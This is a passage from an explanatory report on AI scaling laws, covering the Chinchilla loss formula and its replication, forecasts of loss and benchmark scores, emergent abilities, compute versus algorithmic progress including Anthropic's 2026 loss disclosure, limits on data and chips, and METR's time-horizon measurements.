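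Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run.

### The formula and a worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

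Here L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The term A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The constants come from the fit, and their published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

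For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Increasing both the parameters and the tokens tenfold takes about a hundred times the compute and lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81.

A drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 can look small or large. It raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 14% to 16%, but it also halves the avoidable part of the loss, which is everything above E. Neither measure shows which tasks the larger model could do that the smaller one couldn't, because the formula has no term for a task.

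The constants are also less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, and found that the published formula did not fit them well. The program that fitted the constants had stopped too early, as one of the original team's lead authors confirmed. The original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large. Its error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

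| Constants | Parameters and tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.690 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

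The two versions differ by only 0.03 for a model that someone has trained, and by more for the larger one. The original forecast of 1.81 is slightly below the re-estimated floor of 1.817, so on the new constants no amount of scale would reach it, but that gap is smaller than the floor's standard error of 0.03. The practical advice is unchanged, since the corrected formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods did. The uncorrected formula implied about 70.

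Other papers have had similar problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about the formula, the training set-up and the curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work.

### Forecasts of loss made before the result

Correctly forecasting a new result is stronger evidence for a scaling law than fitting a curve to old ones. The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is training compute and c is the floor on loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using partial results from the run, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training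 data. The final loss almost exactly matched the forecast.

OpenAI made its GPT-4 forecast in advance, and it held over a very long extrapolation. But outsiders can't repeat the fit and have to take OpenAI's word for much of this, because the company did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or training compute.

Marin, a project that publishes its models and intermediate training results, has since made public forecasts. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the project registered a forecast for its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ operations to train. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. In 2026 Marin registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model of a different design, which has 129 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion at a time. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs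 MoE run*, announced that the actual loss was lower, which is a better result for the model but still an error in the forecast.

Accurate forecasts of this kind require more than fitting the standard formula to small runs. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods on seven Delphi runs, after fitting each to 81 smaller ones. The standard formula alone missed by 0.149 on average, Marin's own forecast by 0.018, and a machine-learning model that predicted the standard formula's remaining errors by 0.009. The standard formula's miss is larger than the whole gain of about 0.12 from a hundredfold increase in compute in the worked example, although the comparison is rough because the texts differ. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise found that two newer formulas clearly beat the standard one on seven runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of those in the fit.

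Predictable loss is partly a result of careful engineering. OpenAI put a lot of work into training methods that behave the same way at every size, and all the Delphi models share one recipe. The classic scaling laws also come from runs in which nearly all the text was new to the model, which may stop being possible as developers run short of data.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper collects dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped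 in the same way at 10²³.

Another example is the Word in Context test, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Chinchilla failed too. Then Google trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same type, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and it beat chance without the changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. The earlier failures were therefore not due to a basic flaw in the method, but no one could have predicted from the smaller models' scores when a larger model would succeed.

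Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is *p*⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average digits right, out of 5 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
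| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 2.0 | 1% |
| 60% | 3.0 | 8% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 77% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The same outputs showed smooth improvement when they counted the wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

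This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they saw the loss on the correct answers improve in small models whose accuracy was still near chance, but they could not tell from this at what scale accuracy would rise sharply. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a finding that some abilities appear only once the pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time in small models.

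Multiple-choice tests add a further complication because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while a model's choice also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose a model's probability for the right option rises from 2% to 10%, while its probability for one wrong option rises from 1% to 12%. The loss on the right answer has improved, but the model now picks the wrong one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability on wrong options as the reason such scores are hard to predict.

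For a forecaster, whether an ability is "really" sudden matters less than whether it can be predicted. Someone who needs a correct sum gets little from four correct digits out of five, so a strict score, which counts only fully correct answers, is often the one that matters in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues give a reason to hope that strict scores are predictable, if researchers can find a measure that already improves among small models.

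### How often task scores can be predicted

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered forecasts of its performance on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI had found that the average of −log(pass rate) over a set of problems fell as a power of compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate or nearly so for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The method required problems that even the small models sometimes solved, because log(pass rate) is undefined when the measured pass rate is zero.

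The same report describes a case where extrapolation would have failed. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI's earlier models did worse the larger they were, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier experiment followed a simple trend as the pretraining loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed such a trend. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. The trends also depended on the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one laboratory's experiment and went up and down in another's. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which training dataset looked better.

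The 39% figure is not a general success rate for forecasts of AI capability. The models in that experiment had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and some tasks may look trendless only because small models are all bad at them. Lourie and colleagues found, for example, that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study with a narrow range of losses but showed one in a study with a wider range. A task on which performance jumps may also be predictable with a different curve. Lourie and colleagues say the result reflects current practice, which better methods might improve.

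Some newer methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks and missed by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for standard S-shaped curves. Small average errors are compatible with the finding of 39%, since a task with no trend is still easy to predict if its score barely changes. Averages over many tasks are also easier to predict. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) forecast a score of 0.3837 for a larger model on a combined benchmark, and the model scored 0.3865. However, errors on single tasks can cancel out in an average, so an accurate forecast of the average may not help anyone worried about one dangerous ability.

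A curve can fit past results well and still forecast later ones poorly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) followed one model through training, fitted curves to its first 80,000 steps, and extended them 18-fold. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, every curve fitted the early results well. The curve based on loss missed the final score by 9 percentage points, while one based on a measure designed for the task missed by 0.3.

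*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of zero scores most directly, by giving models part of the solution to make benchmarks easier. In one version, the researchers showed the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. The Delphi models score close to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, until training compute reaches about 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. More help had much the same effect as more scale, so the researchers could fit one curve to both and use it to estimate the score without help.

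In the best case, the forecast used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model, which had a thousand times as much compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three mathematics and expert-knowledge benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

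These tests used existing models, so the researchers could have compared many versions of the method with the known answer. The method also needs a worked solution or a stronger model to supply the hints. That is fine for school mathematics but not for unsolved research problems, and forecasts of AGI depend partly on the ability to solve those.

Loss predicts capabilities better when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that, with fixed data, models with the same pretraining loss have similar capabilities even if their size and architecture differ. If a developer changes the data between model generations, the earlier relationship between loss and capabilities may not hold.

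### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

The standard formula has terms for parameters and training text, but none for reinforcement learning or for letting a model work longer on a question. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can change task scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. A forecast based on pretraining compute alone will therefore miss some of the improvement.

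van Adrichem and colleagues did include models that had gone through this later training, from the Qwen and Gemma families. But they measured scale by the number of parameters. Their curves forecast how a larger model in the same family will do and cannot show what ten times as much reinforcement learning would add. They expect hints to help with predicting the returns to reinforcement learning and performance on long agent tasks, which they have not yet tested.

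One simple way to use extra computation is to have a model attempt a problem many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help only if something can identify a correct one, such as a set of tests for a program.

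The average score on a benchmark is not enough for this calculation. Suppose two models both score 10%, but the first has a 10% chance on every problem, while the second always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. With 20 attempts per problem, the first model reaches 88% and the second stays at 10%. Reinforcement learning depends on *p* in a similar way, because if every attempt at a problem fails, training has no success to reinforce. Forecasting the returns to either method requires data on how success varies from problem to problem, but benchmark tables usually give only the average.

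### Confirmed predictions and extrapolations

| Forecast | Made before the result? | Compute of the final model relative to the models in the fit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's loss | Yes | At least 10,000 times | Very close, by OpenAI's account |
| GPT-4's HumanEval scores | Yes | At least 1,000 times | Close for five groups of problems out of six |
| Loss of the largest Delphi model | Yes, registered | About 300 times | Within 0.2% |
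| GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model, with hints | No | 1,000 times | Within 3 points |
| The same score, without hints | No | 1,000 times | 13 points too low |

The forecasts of loss have been confirmed for models trained with a consistent recipe, but the open forecasts cover a limited range. Marin's two registered runs each used about 10²³ operations, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. For larger runs, the evidence in the table comes from a company reporting on its own model.

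The loss of 1.81 in the worked example is an extrapolation, and scaling laws are most reliable close to the measured range. The model in the example has about 40 times the parameters of the largest one in the original fit, and 28 times the training text. A developer would also need to find 14 trillion tokens of suitable text to train it.

Forecasts of task scores have succeeded for particular benchmarks, mostly where small models already had some success or researchers could give those models hints. Forecasts are still unreliable for a new task chosen without that kind of preparation. None of these laws predicts general cognitive ability, so they alone cannot support a date for AGI.

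## How much of recent progress came from scale?

Some of the largest gains since 2024 came with almost no change in pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902 on the company's own code, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a composite index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out in February 2025, had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137.

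The step from GPT-4o to o3 did not test scaling in the sense of training larger models on more text. It may be evidence for scaling in the broader sense of using more compute anywhere, because reinforcement learning takes compute too. Judging how strong that evidence is requires separating the effect of the extra compute from the effect of the better methods that came with it.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

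That separation requires a measure of capability that spans many years. Single benchmarks are no use for this because models saturate most of them within years or even months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

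Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of known scores. This lets Epoch AI compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted an earlier version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no release dates or compute figures, yet the best models' capability rose in a roughly straight line over time, with each year adding about as much as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A single number can't capture all the differences between models. Several Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images,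 while Gemini models did the reverse.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the deeper objection that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which each point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. This is a problem for claims that progress has sped up, because stretching part of the scale can turn a straight line into a curve. It matters less when researchers compare the compute that two equally capable models needed.

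### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that it grows about sixfold a year. In outline, they find models that reach the same capability at different dates and compare their training compute. At sixfold a year, a capability that took 10²⁵ training operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year later and 2.8 × 10²³ a year after that.

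Better algorithms multiply the effect of compute. If the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor *g* each year and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *e*, their combined effect grows by a factor of *g* × *e*. On a logarithmic scale, the share due to algorithms is ln *e* / (ln *e* + ln *g*). Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute in the largest runs had grown four to five times a year since 2010. With *g* at 4.5 and *e* at 6, algorithms account for 54% of the growth. The share is 42% if *e* is 3 and 60% if *e* is 10. So even with a large error in *e*, the split stays near even if the figure for compute is right.

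The training compute figure is the weak point. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a commenter noted that data on training compute is much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Errors in that data directly affect the estimate of efficiency. Suppose a new model appears to match last year's model with a sixth of the compute. If outsiders have estimated the new model's compute at twice its true value, the real efficiency gain was twelvefold.

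"Algorithms" also covers everything the compute figure leaves out, including better training data, imitation of stronger models, new ideas about how to train, and possibly tuning towards the benchmarks. Epoch AI calls the work "just an early attempt" at joining benchmarks.

A further difficulty is that some methods barely help small models but help large ones a lot. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But with only 10²⁵ operations, the new methods match what the old ones would reach with 2.5 × 10²⁵. The gain at that size is therefore only 2.5-fold, and the rest of the apparent gain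 required the larger run.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published the company's pretraining losses since its first Claude model, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years. He also wrote, according to the same article, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

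He also suggested that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even if it did not limit its own pace of research.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. If compute grew four to five times a year from then on, the largest runs would reach between 1 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026, at least ten times the ceiling that Kaplan gave for most Claude models. That ceiling, 10²⁶, is still about 300 times GPT-3's compute. The disclosure is evidence about the last few years and doesn't show that scale was unimportant over the whole period.

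It may not apply to other companies either. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The table combines the published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Losses can be compared only within a company, because the two companies' losses aren't on a common scale. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal set-up but OpenAI's models in their public set-ups.

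| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
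| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's score rose by 49 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. The loss didn't change during the first 10.5 points of that rise but fell during the rest, so better pretraining probably contributed. However, a lower loss can come from a larger model, more text, better text or a better method, and the table doesn't show which.

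### Did a larger training run produce Claude Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored well above the earlier trend on the company's index. Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model it took as the turning point. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research but withheld the details.

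Outsiders offered a simpler explanation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that the model was about five times larger. On this account, Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount, gaining future capabilities early, but couldn't keep making such increases. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, speculated that Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations to train, based on Anthropic's total compute.

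Price is weak evidence of size, since it also depends on demand and profit margins. Still, some later results fit the explanation. Opus 4.7 was announced nine days after Mythos Preview. A commenter under *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a statement by Anthropic that Opus 4.7 was about one point above the old trend, within the normal error. If Mythos had improved only because of methods that work at any size, Opus 4.7 might have gained from them too, unless Anthropic had started training it too early. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a chart of Anthropic's scores that METR had published and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data well, while a jump alone did not.

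Kaplan's disclosure doesn't rule out a very large run for Mythos. Vladimir Nesov, a forum writer who estimates the compute behind AI models, noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that "most" Claude models could be under 10²⁶ while Mythos and Fable were over it. Nesov did lower other estimates because of the disclosure, and now guesses that the Opus 4 models were trained on 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, down from an assumed 50,000 or so.

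Opus 5.5 is the best evidence for better methods. It came out in September 2026 and belongs to a smaller class of model than Mythos and Fable. Its loss was 0.243, lower than the 0.250 of both Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and it scored 7.5 points more than Fable 5. Within about five months, then, a smaller model had passed the larger ones on both measures. Size may have given Anthropic the capabilities of Mythos early, but better training soon produced more from less. (A smaller model can still use a lot of compute if it trains for long enough, so even this comparison isn't clean.)

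### What follows if the runs did not grow much

On one reading, these years weaken the claim about size. If companies reached the frontier with runs well below the expected trend, the gains came from research ideas, and no scaling law predicts when researchers will find the next one. A forecast of AGI by 2028 then depends on continued discovery as well as more chips. Most of the very large runs that the trend implied don't seem to have happened, at least at Anthropic, so it would be wrong to conclude that larger models failed. The claim that those runs would have produced much better models has been tested less than people thought.

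The other reading is that counting only the compute of a single training run understates compute's contribution. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for reinforcement learning. A better algorithm may come from thousands of trial runs whose compute isn't counted in the finished model's total. Companies also use more compute when a model reasons at length or works in a team of agents. And if some methods help mainly at scale, as in Davidson's example, some of the progress credited to algorithms is due to compute.

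This reply is reasonable, but reinforcement learning supports it less than it might seem to. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its 10²⁶ ceiling includes training after pretraining, so most of the 2026 models stayed under it even with reinforcement learning counted. The ceiling excludes compute for experiments, for synthetic data and for running the models. Anthropic has begun to publish a measure of how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and several years of such figures from several companies would help to settle the question. Davidson thinks scale-dependence makes only a small difference to the estimates that companies probably use, because they compare models a few months apart.

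Reinforcement learning also makes it hard to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The forum writer nostalgebraist later broke this down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress sped up about twofold in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both speedups, with Anthropic adopting it later. If so, a new method gave each company a productive new use for compute, and there is no natural way to divide the credit between the method and the compute.

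Pretraining has also started to improve faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks that a very large part of this acceleration came from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it. 机器之心 reports that, in METR's analysis, capability scores accelerated much less than the decline in loss. One possible reason is that OpenAI measures the loss on its own code, and models may have improved more on code than elsewhere.

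Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on compute put AGI in the 2030s. If a forecaster overestimates how much compute went into today's systems, they will also overestimate how much a given capability requires, and their date for AGI will tend to be too late. But if they credited larger training runs with gains that came from a burst of new ideas, and the burst ends, their date will be too early. The disclosure makes these forecasts less certain, but it doesn't show whether their dates should be earlier or later.

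### Can the inputs keep growing?

Human-written text is the scaling input with the clearest limit. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that if trends continued, developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

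At 20 tokens per parameter, the stock of text limits how much compute a training run can use. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the central estimate of 300 trillion. The whole 300 trillion would be enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, and the low estimate of 100 trillion for only 3 × 10²⁷. Developers who train smaller models on more text reach the limit with less compute. Developers can go past the limit by repeating text, generating artificial data or relying more on reinforcement learning, which needs tasks that a program can grade rather than more text. None of these is certain to work as well as new text.

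Chips, power and money have no fixed ceiling, but each tenfold increase in compute takes ten times as much of all three. The table shows what a 100-day run on H100 chips would need. It assumes each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40% of its maximum), draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, and costs $2 an hour to rent, the price Todd gives for spring 2026.

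| Training compute | Chips | Power | Rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 0.04 gigawatts | $140 million |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 0.4 gigawatts | $1.4 billion |
| 10²⁸ | 2.9 million | 4 gigawatts | $14 billion |
| 10²⁹ | 29 million | 40 gigawatts | $140 billion |

Newer chips do more for each watt and dollar, so a company would need less power and money than the lower rows show. The table also leaves out experiments and the chips that serve customers. A run of 10²⁷ still looks affordable for a large AI company, but one of 10²⁹ on this hardware would take most of the 50 gigawatts that Anthropic asked the White House to plan for by 2027.

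Judging by prices, chips seem to have been scarce already in early 2026. Todd reports that the cost of renting compute, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. The rise could have been a temporary effect of new coding agents. The leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If that growth continued, it could pay for several more years of larger training runs, but Todd doubts that Anthropic could sustain its rate, partly because there isn't enough compute to serve so many customers.

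A company can also choose to delay a training run. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. At that size, it would be a better test of the effect of scale than most of the 2026 models, provided that Anthropic also reports how the same methods perform in a smaller run.

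If the largest runs stopped growing and efficiency still rose sixfold a year, the combined effect of compute and algorithms would grow sixfold a year instead of 27-fold, which is a little over half the previous speed on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown would probably be worse if companies also ran short of compute for experiments, because they would find better algorithms more slowly.

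## What do tests show about capability and reliability?

Test results help check the second claim of the scaling hypothesis, that useful capability and reliability keep rising with scale. But they can't show on their own how much of the progress came from scale. Capability means what a model can do on at least some attempts, and reliability means how often it succeeds at a given kind of work. Capability has risen very fast, most clearly on problems whose answers a computer can check. Reliability has risen too, but it lags well behind, and the best models still fail at everyday work often enough that someone has to check the results.

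### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of both capability and reliability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it.

1. They assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The longest take a working day or more. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs up to 30 times faster.
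2. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and recorded 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length.
3. They ran each of 12 leading models about eight times on every task and counted each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task.
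5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and did the same for 80%.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide up the problems.

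How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. METR's testers were new to the code they worked on, like freelancers or new hires. Kwa and colleagues found that on some real issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The testers also succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, so a model with a 50% success rate isn't being compared with people who always finish.

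### How fast the horizon is growing, and how well anyone knows its level

The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rate from the November update.

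| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR, November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

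Growth has probably sped up since 2024, but how much is uncertain. Part of the change in January came from the new tasks, which lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89, still much shorter than the long-run doubling time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, Greenblatt (2025) had found a milder acceleration, with a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

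The level of the time horizon is much less certain than its growth. In January METR estimated 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 (95% interval: just under 2 hours to 8 hours) and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours). The intervals are wide mainly because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

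The November update was meant to fix the shortage of long tasks. Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so it is uncertain how long those tasks take people.

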